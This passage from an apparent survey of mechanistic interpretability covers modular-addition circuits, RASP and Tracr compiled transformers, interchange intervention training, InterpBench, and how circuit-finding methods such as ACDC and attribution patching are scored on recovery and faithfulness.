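A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the program's estimates may be too conservative. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about the coset account, which correctly describes part of what the networks do. A successful proof is strong evidence that the explanation describes something real about the weights, though a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

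The interventions gave weaker support for the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments by Stander and colleagues on a network for which the account could not be right, and got broadly similar results. The interventions could have disproved the account, but getting the results it predicted did little to confirm it.

### Attempts at a general account

Since then, researchers have looked for a description that covers all of these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number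 is in both cosets.

A prime modulus such as 13 has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers close together on one of the circles. Suppose some neurons narrow the sum of 10 and 4 down to 0, 1 and 2, which are neighbours at frequency 1, and others narrow it down to 7, 1 and 8, which are neighbours at frequency 2. Only 1 is in both groups. Real neurons respond to wider ranges and with varying strength, so a network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly. The team proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

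The account fits both the Clock and the Pizza because it doesn't specify how the network computes each step. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict which wrong answers will come close. McCracken and colleagues also leave some basic questions open, including how many neurons each frequency needs. They suggest that networks will use cosets or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

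Another approach is to prove what training will produce. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any finite group, each neuron in a simplified two-layer network almost certainly ends up using a single representation (along with its mirror image, if the weights are real-valued). In modular addition, the representations are the frequencies, so the proof helps to explain why Nanda and colleagues found neurons that each use one frequency. It also supports what Chughtai and colleagues observed about individual neurons. But the network in the proof squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, and it trains on every possible pair, so the result doesn't settle how ReLU networks combine their neurons or why they succeed on pairs they haven't seen.

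The circles have turned up in many other experiments. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that they appear consistently across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometric calculations in a model that adds numbers shown as images. But Zhong and colleagues found many networks without circular embeddings, which is a reason not to assume that a new network works this way.

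### What complete access settled

With access to every weight and input, researchers established which frequencies a network depends on and what individual neurons respond to. Later teams kept most of these findings even when they rejected the explanations built on them. The teams disagreed mainly about how the neurons work together, and more data of the same kind didn't resolve the disagreements. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites a call for auditing standards that followed a similar pattern, in which two papers conflicted and a third found both partly correct.

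Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as the same method. The Clock and the Pizza count as one method if an explanation only has to say that the network narrows down the answer using several circles, but as two if it has to predict the scores of wrong answers. Even with complete access to the network, researchers can't tell from the network alone which description people need. There may also be more than one good explanation at a given level of detail, a possibility that other researchers have tested by exhaustively counting rival explanations.

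Knowing the mathematics helped researchers think of possible methods, much as human rationales can suggest which words to test. But it would have been a poor standard for judging explanations of these networks, because researchers who expected the Clock method would have marked down a correct description of the Pizza method. They can avoid this problem by compiling a network from a program, so that they know its method before they test any explanation.

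## How are networks with a known circuit built?

To know a network's circuit before studying it, researchers have to build the circuit into it themselves. They can calculate the weights directly from a program, or they can train a network and penalise it whenever its internal steps depart from the program's. Either way, the program must consist of steps that a transformer can carry out.

### RASP, a language for transformers

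Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small language of such steps, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two lists, the input tokens and their positions, and turns them into new lists of the same length. It has three main operations:

- An elementwise operation changes each entry of a list separately, as an MLP layer does. Adding 2 to every entry of [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 4, 5].
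- Select decides, for each pair of positions, whether one of them should read from the other. This corresponds to the pattern of an attention head.
- Aggregate gives each position the average of the entries it selected. This corresponds to the head's output.

In RASP, aggregate is the only operation that moves information between positions, just as attention is the only part of a transformer that does so. RASP also has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

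A program for the running fraction of "x" needs three lines:

```
mark     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, mark)
```

The program marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Each position then selects itself and all earlier positions, and averages their marks. For the input x a x x, the steps are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
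| Token | x | a | x | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Average of the marks | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer, without any training. It works in six steps:

1. Trace the program to find which operations use the results of which others.
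2. List the values that each result could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP block, and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each result, and connect the parts through them.
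6. Write everything out as weight matrices.

Tracr compiles the running-fraction program into a network with four layers, which alternate between attention and MLP. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and are there only because Tracr's transformers always start with attention and pair each attention layer with an MLP. The first MLP layer reads each token and writes the mark. The second attention layer reads the positions and the marks, and writes the average. Tracr sets this layer's weights so that the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the others get almost none. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions.

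The circuit therefore runs from the tokens through the first MLP layer and then the second attention layer to the output. Another edge carries the positions to that attention layer. Researchers don't have to infer this from experiments. Even so, the edge carrying positions seems to matter under some kinds of ablation but not others, as Miller and colleagues found with a similar network.

### Why compiled networks are poor stand-ins

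Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, which is very unlike a trained network. Compiled networks also give every quantity its own dimensions. Trained networks probably don't, because they seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a network can fit three features into two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, though reading one feature then picks up some of the others.

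These differences could make a poor explanation method look good. A method that examines one dimension at a time would find the marks for "x" immediately in the compiled network, but it could fail on a trained network that spreads the same information over many shared dimensions. A good method could also look poor if it relies on something that only trained networks have. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. They also note that RASP can't express circuits that make some words more likely and others less likely, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do.

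The team tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They kept the compiled layers fixed and trained a single matrix that mapped the residual stream to fewer dimensions. The running-fraction network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14, with some of its less important features in superposition.

But compression could also change the method a network used. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single quantity. The training that made the network more natural had also allowed it to depart from the program, so the program no longer described it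 exactly and could not serve as a fully reliable answer key.

### Training a network to follow a program

Researchers who want a trained network with a known circuit have to check its internal steps during training. Weiss and colleagues did this for attention. They trained a small transformer to count, for each token in a list, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does, and penalised the transformer when its attention patterns differed from those of a RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns similar to the program's. However, an attention pattern only shows where a head reads from, not what information it takes from there.

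Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method that tests the information itself, called interchange intervention training. They wanted to help networks generalise by giving them a sensible internal structure. The method applies the same swap to the program and the network:

1. Choose a variable in the program, and choose the components of the network that should carry it.
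2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. Record the output.
4. Run the network on the base, but give the chosen components the activations they have on the source.
5. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the program's.
6. Repeat with other inputs and variables.

The swap in the network is a form of activation patching, used here to train the network instead of to study it. Let P be the program, N the network, V the variable and A the components that should carry it. For a base b and a source s, the loss is

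interchange loss = Σ Loss(P(b, with V from s), N(b, with A from s))

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and "Loss" is any standard measure of the difference between two outputs. If the sum is zero, every swap in the network has the same effect as the matching swap in the program. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

A network can give the right answer to every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that checks whether two statements are both true. One component should carry the first statement and another the second, and the network answers "true" if their outputs add up to more than 1. If the first statement is true, it adds 0.45 to its own component and 0.05 to the other. If the second is true, it adds 0.50 to its own component and 0.05 to the other. When both are true, the total is 1.05, so the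 answer is right.

If only the second statement is true in the base and only the first is true in the source, swapping in the first component's activation from the source should make both statements count as true. But the swap combines 0.45 from the source with 0.50 from the base, a total of 0.95, and the network answers "false". The network had depended on the leaks. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) gave the right result. A single training update raised this to 100%.

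### Components outside the intended circuit

Interchange intervention training never swaps the components that carry no variable, so they can still affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that calculates 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit.

Suppose the intended component, A, outputs 3x + 2, while B outputs x and C outputs −x. The network adds the three outputs. B and C cancel out, so every answer is right. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping A gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which is what the program gives for 5, so the interchange loss is zero. But swapping B gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the answer should still be 5, so B affects the output even though the answer key leaves it out.

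Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping components outside the circuit and penalising any effect on the answer. They call the result strict interchange intervention training. If U is a component outside the circuit and y is the right answer for the base, the additional loss is

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y, N(b, with U from s))

For the swap of B above, the loss compares 9 with 5, which adds 16 to the total if the loss uses squared error. The network can remove this penalty by making B's output the same for every input. The training also includes an ordinary loss on the network's answers without any swaps.

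### The InterpBench networks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained in this way. For 85 of them, the intended circuit comes from a RASP program compiled by Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that other researchers generated with language models. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit, whose three steps detect the repeated name, pass this information on and raise the logits of the other names.

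The tasks are simple. One network calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", another removes repeated tokens, and another labels tokens as positive, negative or neutral according to their emojis. The compiled versions usually had one or two attention heads per layer, but the team gave the networks up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They assigned each head in the program to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the network.

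The team trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until each scored 100% on both intervention tests, using inputs held back from training. The tests are interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the answer unchanged. The team later added 69 networks, many of which scored slightly below 100%. The lowest score was 99.6%, on the strict test, for a network that counts how often each token occurs.

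When the team trained networks without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often changed the output. In the 16 main networks, which were trained with this loss, swapping such a component almost never changed the output. The largest effect was in the running-fraction network, where swapping one outside component changed 9% of the outputs by at least 0.05.

The separation is much cleaner than in GPT-2 small, where Gupta and colleagues measured the same kind of effect for the published indirect object circuit, leaving out the first MLP layer. The average effect was 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. In the InterpBench network for the same task, swapping a typical circuit component changed nearly every answer. The published circuit may be incomplete, but the team also suggests that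 GPT-2 small spreads the computation over more components. If so, the built circuits would be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network.

### Do the weights look natural?

To see whether strict training produces realistic weights, the team compared several versions of the running-fraction network with an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence between their weights and the ordinary network's was 6.87 for the compiled version and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. This improvement is large, but it comes from a single task. The measure also compares only how common weights of each size are, not where they sit in the network, so two networks could match closely and still work differently.

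Another comparison was closer to how researchers would use the networks. The team ran ACDC, the edge-removing algorithm described earlier, at several thresholds. Each time, they replaced the components it rejected with averages and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the average correlation between these accuracies and those of ordinary networks was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. Networks trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer to ordinary networks on both comparisons (0.12 on the previous one and 0.86 on this one), but the team considers these differences too small to support a conclusion.

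The strictly trained networks had realistic weights but very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them until they were perfect on both tests. Search methods that rely on gradients could therefore do badly on InterpBench for a reason that wouldn't apply to ordinary networks.

### Effects under zero ablation

The team also checked the circuits with kinds of ablation that they hadn't used in training. When they replaced one component at a time with its average activation, the results were much the same as with swaps. When they replaced it with zeros, components outside the circuit affected the output in half of the 16 networks, sometimes strongly. These are the largest effects of any component outside the circuit in five of the networks, as the share of outputs that changed:

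| Task | Swap | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Open minus closed brackets, as fractions | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counting words by length | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Detecting spam | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Labelling emojis | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strictness loss allows for this. In the 3x + 2 example, A could output 3x while B always outputs 2. Swapping B's output or replacing it with its average would change nothing, so the strictness loss would be zero. Replacing it with zero would turn the answer into 3x. As this explanation predicts, the activations of most outside components with large effects hardly varied. One exception was the last MLP layer in the network that counts words by length, and the team doesn't know what that layer does.

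Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Both could be right, because different kinds of ablation can define different circuits, as they do for the indirect object task. For example, a component that always adds 2 belongs in a circuit that contains everything the network needs, but not in one that shows only how the network distinguishes between inputs.

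Ablating everything outside the circuit at once, the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, gave a result that is harder to explain away. When the team replaced those activations with their averages, none of the running-fraction network's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right answer, and accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The team points out that such a large intervention can push a network into states it never normally enters. They also show that 84% of the running-fraction outputs were within 0.25 of the right answer and 99% were within 0.5. But the 0.5 threshold is very generous for a fraction between 0 and 1, since a network that always answered 1/2 would always meet it.

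A circuit that researchers deliberately build into a network can therefore fail the usual test of faithfulness. This may be partly because the team swapped the components outside the circuit one at a time during training, and small effects can add up when all of them change together. For the 69 later networks, the team swapped an average of half these components at once, chosen at random, to stop the network from developing backups among them.

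### What the known circuits leave open

The circuits also describe little of what happens inside each component. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks at the level of whole attention heads, so they know which head should carry a piece of information but not how the head calculates it. Two networks with the same known circuit could use different calculations inside the same head.

The networks are very small and each performs only one task, which the team acknowledges as the main limits. A language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks, and this is one of the main reasons its circuits are hard to find. The team left out sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features, because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test. They suggest training each network on several circuits next. They also argue that a method that fails on InterpBench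 won't give faithful results on large models. This is plausible for methods that patch activations, but less certain for those that depend on gradients.

The training doesn't always succeed. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed more networks with known circuits to train a separate network to recognise circuits. They applied strict training to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench but kept only the 8 networks that passed their check. These networks added to the variety of programs, but each network still performs a single task.

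### Larger networks with simpler circuits

Another approach is to make a network's circuits easier to find, without deciding in advance what they should be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training determined which weights were zero, unlike in Tracr, and a single model learned to do many things.

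The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well after they replaced the activations of all other parts with their averages. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

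One circuit resembles the compiled running-fraction network. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and the model uses this average to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If the model measures a list's depth this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

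This is good evidence for the bracket circuit, but it is the same kind of evidence that supports published circuits. Gao and colleagues inferred the circuits by removing parts of a trained model, and no program specifies what the model should contain. They say that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. Drori set a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 parts.

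In another experiment, the right pronoun had to match the first of two names. In all the sentences Drori used for the search, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, which this second rule can't explain. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero on those sentences, so they followed a rule that the model wasn't using. Drori replaced activations with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones.

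Sparse weights may still help researchers check a circuit in detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

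In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained ordinary and sparse transformers on nine tasks. The models had about 416 million parameters, counting those set to zero. Each model had to predict the next step of a short logical proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Some tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. Others combined rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu wrote the rules that generated the problems, so they knew how each proof should go, but they still had to extract the circuits from the trained models.

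One study compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model where 75% of the weights were zero. The two sets overlapped a lot when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but much less when the choice was random. Much of the apparent agreement between the models therefore came from the tie-breaking rule, even though the logic of every proof was known.

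## How well do circuit-finding methods recover a known circuit?

When a network has a known circuit, researchers can run a search method on the network and check how many of the circuit's edges it finds. Most methods score every edge instead of choosing a fixed set, so researchers usually grade the ranking with AUROC, as Conmy and colleagues did with published circuits.

### Grading a ranking of edges

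AUROC compares each true edge with each false one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the true edge scores higher + half of any tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a network has two true edges, which a method scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three false edges, which it scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a true edge with a false one. The true edge has the higher score in five of those pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

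A score below 0.5 means that false edges tend to rank above true ones. Reversing the ranking in the example would give 1/6, or 0.17. If a method scored this low on many networks, it would be detecting the circuit but ranking the edges in reverse. On a single small network, a low score may be due to chance, because one edge can change the score a lot. If the true edge at 0.4 had scored 0.05, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.5.

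High AUROC scores can also mislead, because circuits usually contain only a small share of the edges. In a network with 50 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a method could rank 50 false edges first, then all the true ones, then the other false ones. Its AUROC would be 0.95, because each true edge ranks above 950 of the 1,000 false ones, but a circuit made of its top 50 edges would contain no true edges.

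### How the methods score edges

Exact edge patching replaces the signal on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, runs the network and records how much the output changes. It then restores that edge before testing the next. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so this takes about 32,000 runs for each prompt. ACDC also patches edges one at a time, but it does not restore the edges it rejects, so each test depends on the earlier ones.

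Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a signal changes slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted signal − normal signal) × gradient at the normal signal

Attribution patching needs only a few passes through the network, but it assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the corrupted signal. Suppose the output equals the signal up to 1 and then stays at 1. The normal signal is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, so patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

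The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal cases. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. One variant gets the intermediate points by blending the two inputs, and another by blending the activations inside the network.

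A learned mask gives each edge or component a gate that can be open, closed or partly open. Researchers train the gates to preserve the network's behaviour, with a penalty for leaving them open. A larger penalty gives a smaller circuit. Subnetwork probing is one such method.

### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks: ACDC, both forms of attribution patching, and subnetwork probing with gates on either components or edges. ACDC beat subnetwork probing with gates on components (p ≈ 0.0004). If you picked one AUROC from each of these two methods at random, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good on a smaller set of tasks, most of which used published circuits as the reference.

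ACDC also did significantly better than plain attribution patching, which performed poorly, and better than subnetwork probing on edges. It did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a moderate difference. Attribution patching with integrated gradients also did not differ significantly from subnetwork probing on edges, which ACDC had beaten. On one network, though, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

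Gupta and colleagues suggest that plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing did badly because the networks' gradients were very small. Small gradients alone can't explain attribution patching's poor results, because if every gradient in a network were a thousand times smaller, every edge's score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change. The gradients must be small for some true edges but not for others, which would happen if some signals had reached a flat region like the one in the example. Integrated gradients would correct for that, which fits the results. Uniformly small gradients could still hurt subnetwork probing, because the penalty for open gates in its learned masks could outweigh them.

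Later results suggest that plain attribution patching fails badly on a few networks instead of doing slightly worse on all of them. Tan and colleagues reran the methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench, after removing 48 InterpBench networks whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. InterpBench is therefore less varied than its size suggests. Plain attribution patching had a median AUROC of 0.960, close to 0.979 for ACDC and 0.975 for the integrated-gradients version. Its mean was 0.896, compared with 0.956 for ACDC and 0.949 for the integrated-gradients version. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten InterpBench networks when they measured behaviour instead of recovery. Circuits from plain attribution patching gave the full model's answer more than 95% of the time on eight networks, but only 59% and 26% of the time on the other two.

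Tan and colleagues calculated their AUROCs from every available threshold. When they instead used ten fixed circuit sizes, ACDC fell from first place to below two of their own methods, so small differences in AUROC may be weak evidence of which method is better.

The team also allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit had, typically about 6% of the total. Under this limit, ACDC had a median precision of 0.71 and a median recall of 0.56. For the integrated-gradients version, both medians were 0.58. The best methods therefore missed around 40% of the true edges in a typical network, even though their AUROCs were close to 1.

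### MIB's measures and its one known circuit

Mueller and colleagues included one network with a built-in circuit in their MIB benchmark. The rest of the circuit-finding tests use four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. These models have no known circuits, so MIB scores a method by how well its circuits preserve the model's behaviour. It calculates the faithfulness score f for circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

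- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's score. Zero is best.

Suppose one method's circuits score 0.4 over the smaller half of the size range and 1.8 over the larger half. Its CPR is (0.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.1 and its CMD is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. Another method's circuits score 0.9 at every size, giving a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first method has the higher CPR because its large circuits outperform the full model, but the second method's circuits are much more like the model.

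Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, recommend CMD when the aim is to explain everything the model does on a task, including behaviour that nobody wants. CMD is therefore the more relevant measure of an explanation's faithfulness. These are the results for the built network, and for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task:

| Method | AUROC on the built network (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
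|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Attribution patching with average activations recovered the built circuit better than two of the other three search methods, but its CMD on GPT-2 small was by far the worst of the four. Integrated gradients with blended inputs had the lowest AUROC of the four but tied for the best CMD.

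### Why recovery and faithfulness rank methods differently

The two columns of the table come from different networks, so differences between the networks, rather than the measures, could explain part of the conflict. Tan and colleagues make a fairer comparison by calculating both kinds of score on the same 16 networks. The table below measures recovery by average precision, which is higher when a method ranks true edges near the top. Two of the methods are the team's own adaptations of techniques for graphs. One is a recogniser trained on other networks' known circuits, and the other is a mask generator trained to preserve the output of the network under study.

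| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| Mask generator | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Trained recogniser | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.352 | 0.138 |

The two measures agree fairly well on the same networks. ACDC and integrated gradients are among the best three on both. The measures disagree most about how the trained recogniser compares with subnetwork probing on edges. The two methods have almost the same average precision, but the recogniser's distance from the full model is nearly four times as large. Tan and colleagues point out that they trained the recogniser to find the true edges, while subnetwork probing learns masks that preserve behaviour. Each method does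 relatively better on the measure closer to its training.

Edges that back each other up can also pull the two measures apart. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching edge 1 − effect of patching edge 2

Suppose either of two edges can carry the answer alone. Patching one changes nothing, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 3, so the interaction is −3 − 0 − 0 = −3. Exact patching tests each edge with all the others intact, so it gives both a score of zero. ACDC removes one edge and then keeps the other, because removing that too would lower the logit difference. Its circuit still gives the answer but contains only one of the two edges, so it scores lower on recovery but not on faithfulness.

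Recovery also depends on how a method treats the sign of an edge's effect. If a method ranks edges by how much they help the right answer, an edge in the known circuit that lowers the right answer's logit ends up at the bottom. Such a ranking can get a high CPR but scores lower on recovery.

The kind of ablation explains another part of the conflict. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit by replacing the activations outside it with values from another input. Attribution patching had a better CMD with this kind of replacement than with average activations in all 11 combinations of language model and task that Arad and colleagues list. On the built network, it recovered slightly more of the circuit with average activations. A method can therefore get a better faithfulness score partly because it searches with the same ablation that the test uses.

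CMD and CPR also depend mostly on very large circuits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that MIB tests circuits at sizes spaced roughly logarithmically but calculates the area on a linear scale. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges therefore account for only about a tenth of the area. In the networks that Tan and colleagues tested, where the typical true circuit had about 6% of the edges, about 94% of the area came from circuits larger than the true one. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its circuits improve as they grow from half the network to all of it.

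Finally, when researchers ablate the rest of a network, its known circuit may not be the one that best matches the full network's output. Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench networks with circuits of the same size found by integrated gradients. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with values from other prompts and recorded how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network. The built-in circuits matched it 97.3% to 100% of the time. The circuits found by integrated gradients had a higher average on nine of the ten networks and tied on the other.

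This result shows that a method could score lower on recovery while getting better at imitating the network. It doesn't prove that the built-in circuits are wrong, because the team tested them with every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that may do nothing. A search method with the same number of edges could replace those with others that help under ablation.

Geng and colleagues also altered the built-in circuits at random without changing their size, and checked whether the version with the better faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any network. When they used zeros instead (zero ablation), this happened in up to 77.2% of comparisons. On one network, the worse circuits that got better scores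 gave the full network's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were compared with. Recovery and faithfulness are therefore much more likely to conflict under zero ablation.

In an extreme example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran six search methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the reference is only the published circuit. It scored the circuits by setting everything outside them to zero. One method, CDT, got a perfect faithfulness score of 1.000, although none of its top-ranked heads were in the published circuit. Another found two-thirds of the published heads, more than any other method, but scored only 0.217. Each result comes from a single run, and the reference is incomplete. Quite different circuits can also be equally faithful.

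### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in two ways. They averaged the edge scores from several kinds of attribution patching, and they used those scores as the starting point for a learned mask. Using both together gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching.

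Another team tried to choose edges more carefully from the integrated-gradients scores. An edge can seem helpful on some prompts and harmful on others, so the team repeatedly resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved part of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest with edges with large effects in either direction. This method had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 for the indirect object task on Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, it did worse than integrated gradients with blended inputs, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

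In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen 2.5 for the same task.

No submission has a score for the network with the built-in circuit. Brunello and colleagues reported recovering the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, but that is a published circuit rather than one built into the network. The shared task therefore shows that the new methods can find circuits that preserve behaviour better, but not whether they find more of the true edges.

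### Results from 2026

Matryoshka Attribution, a learned mask from Arora and colleagues, topped MIB's leaderboard in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They trained it with a randomly chosen circuit size at each step, so that a single ranking of the edges would work for every size.

The leaderboard uses CPR, and an average of 5.6 is only possible if many circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits with those from a rival, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole components instead of edges. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random edge rankings had CMDs of 0.68 to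 0.75 in the shared task, so by this measure the leading method's circuits were probably less like the full model than random ones would have been.

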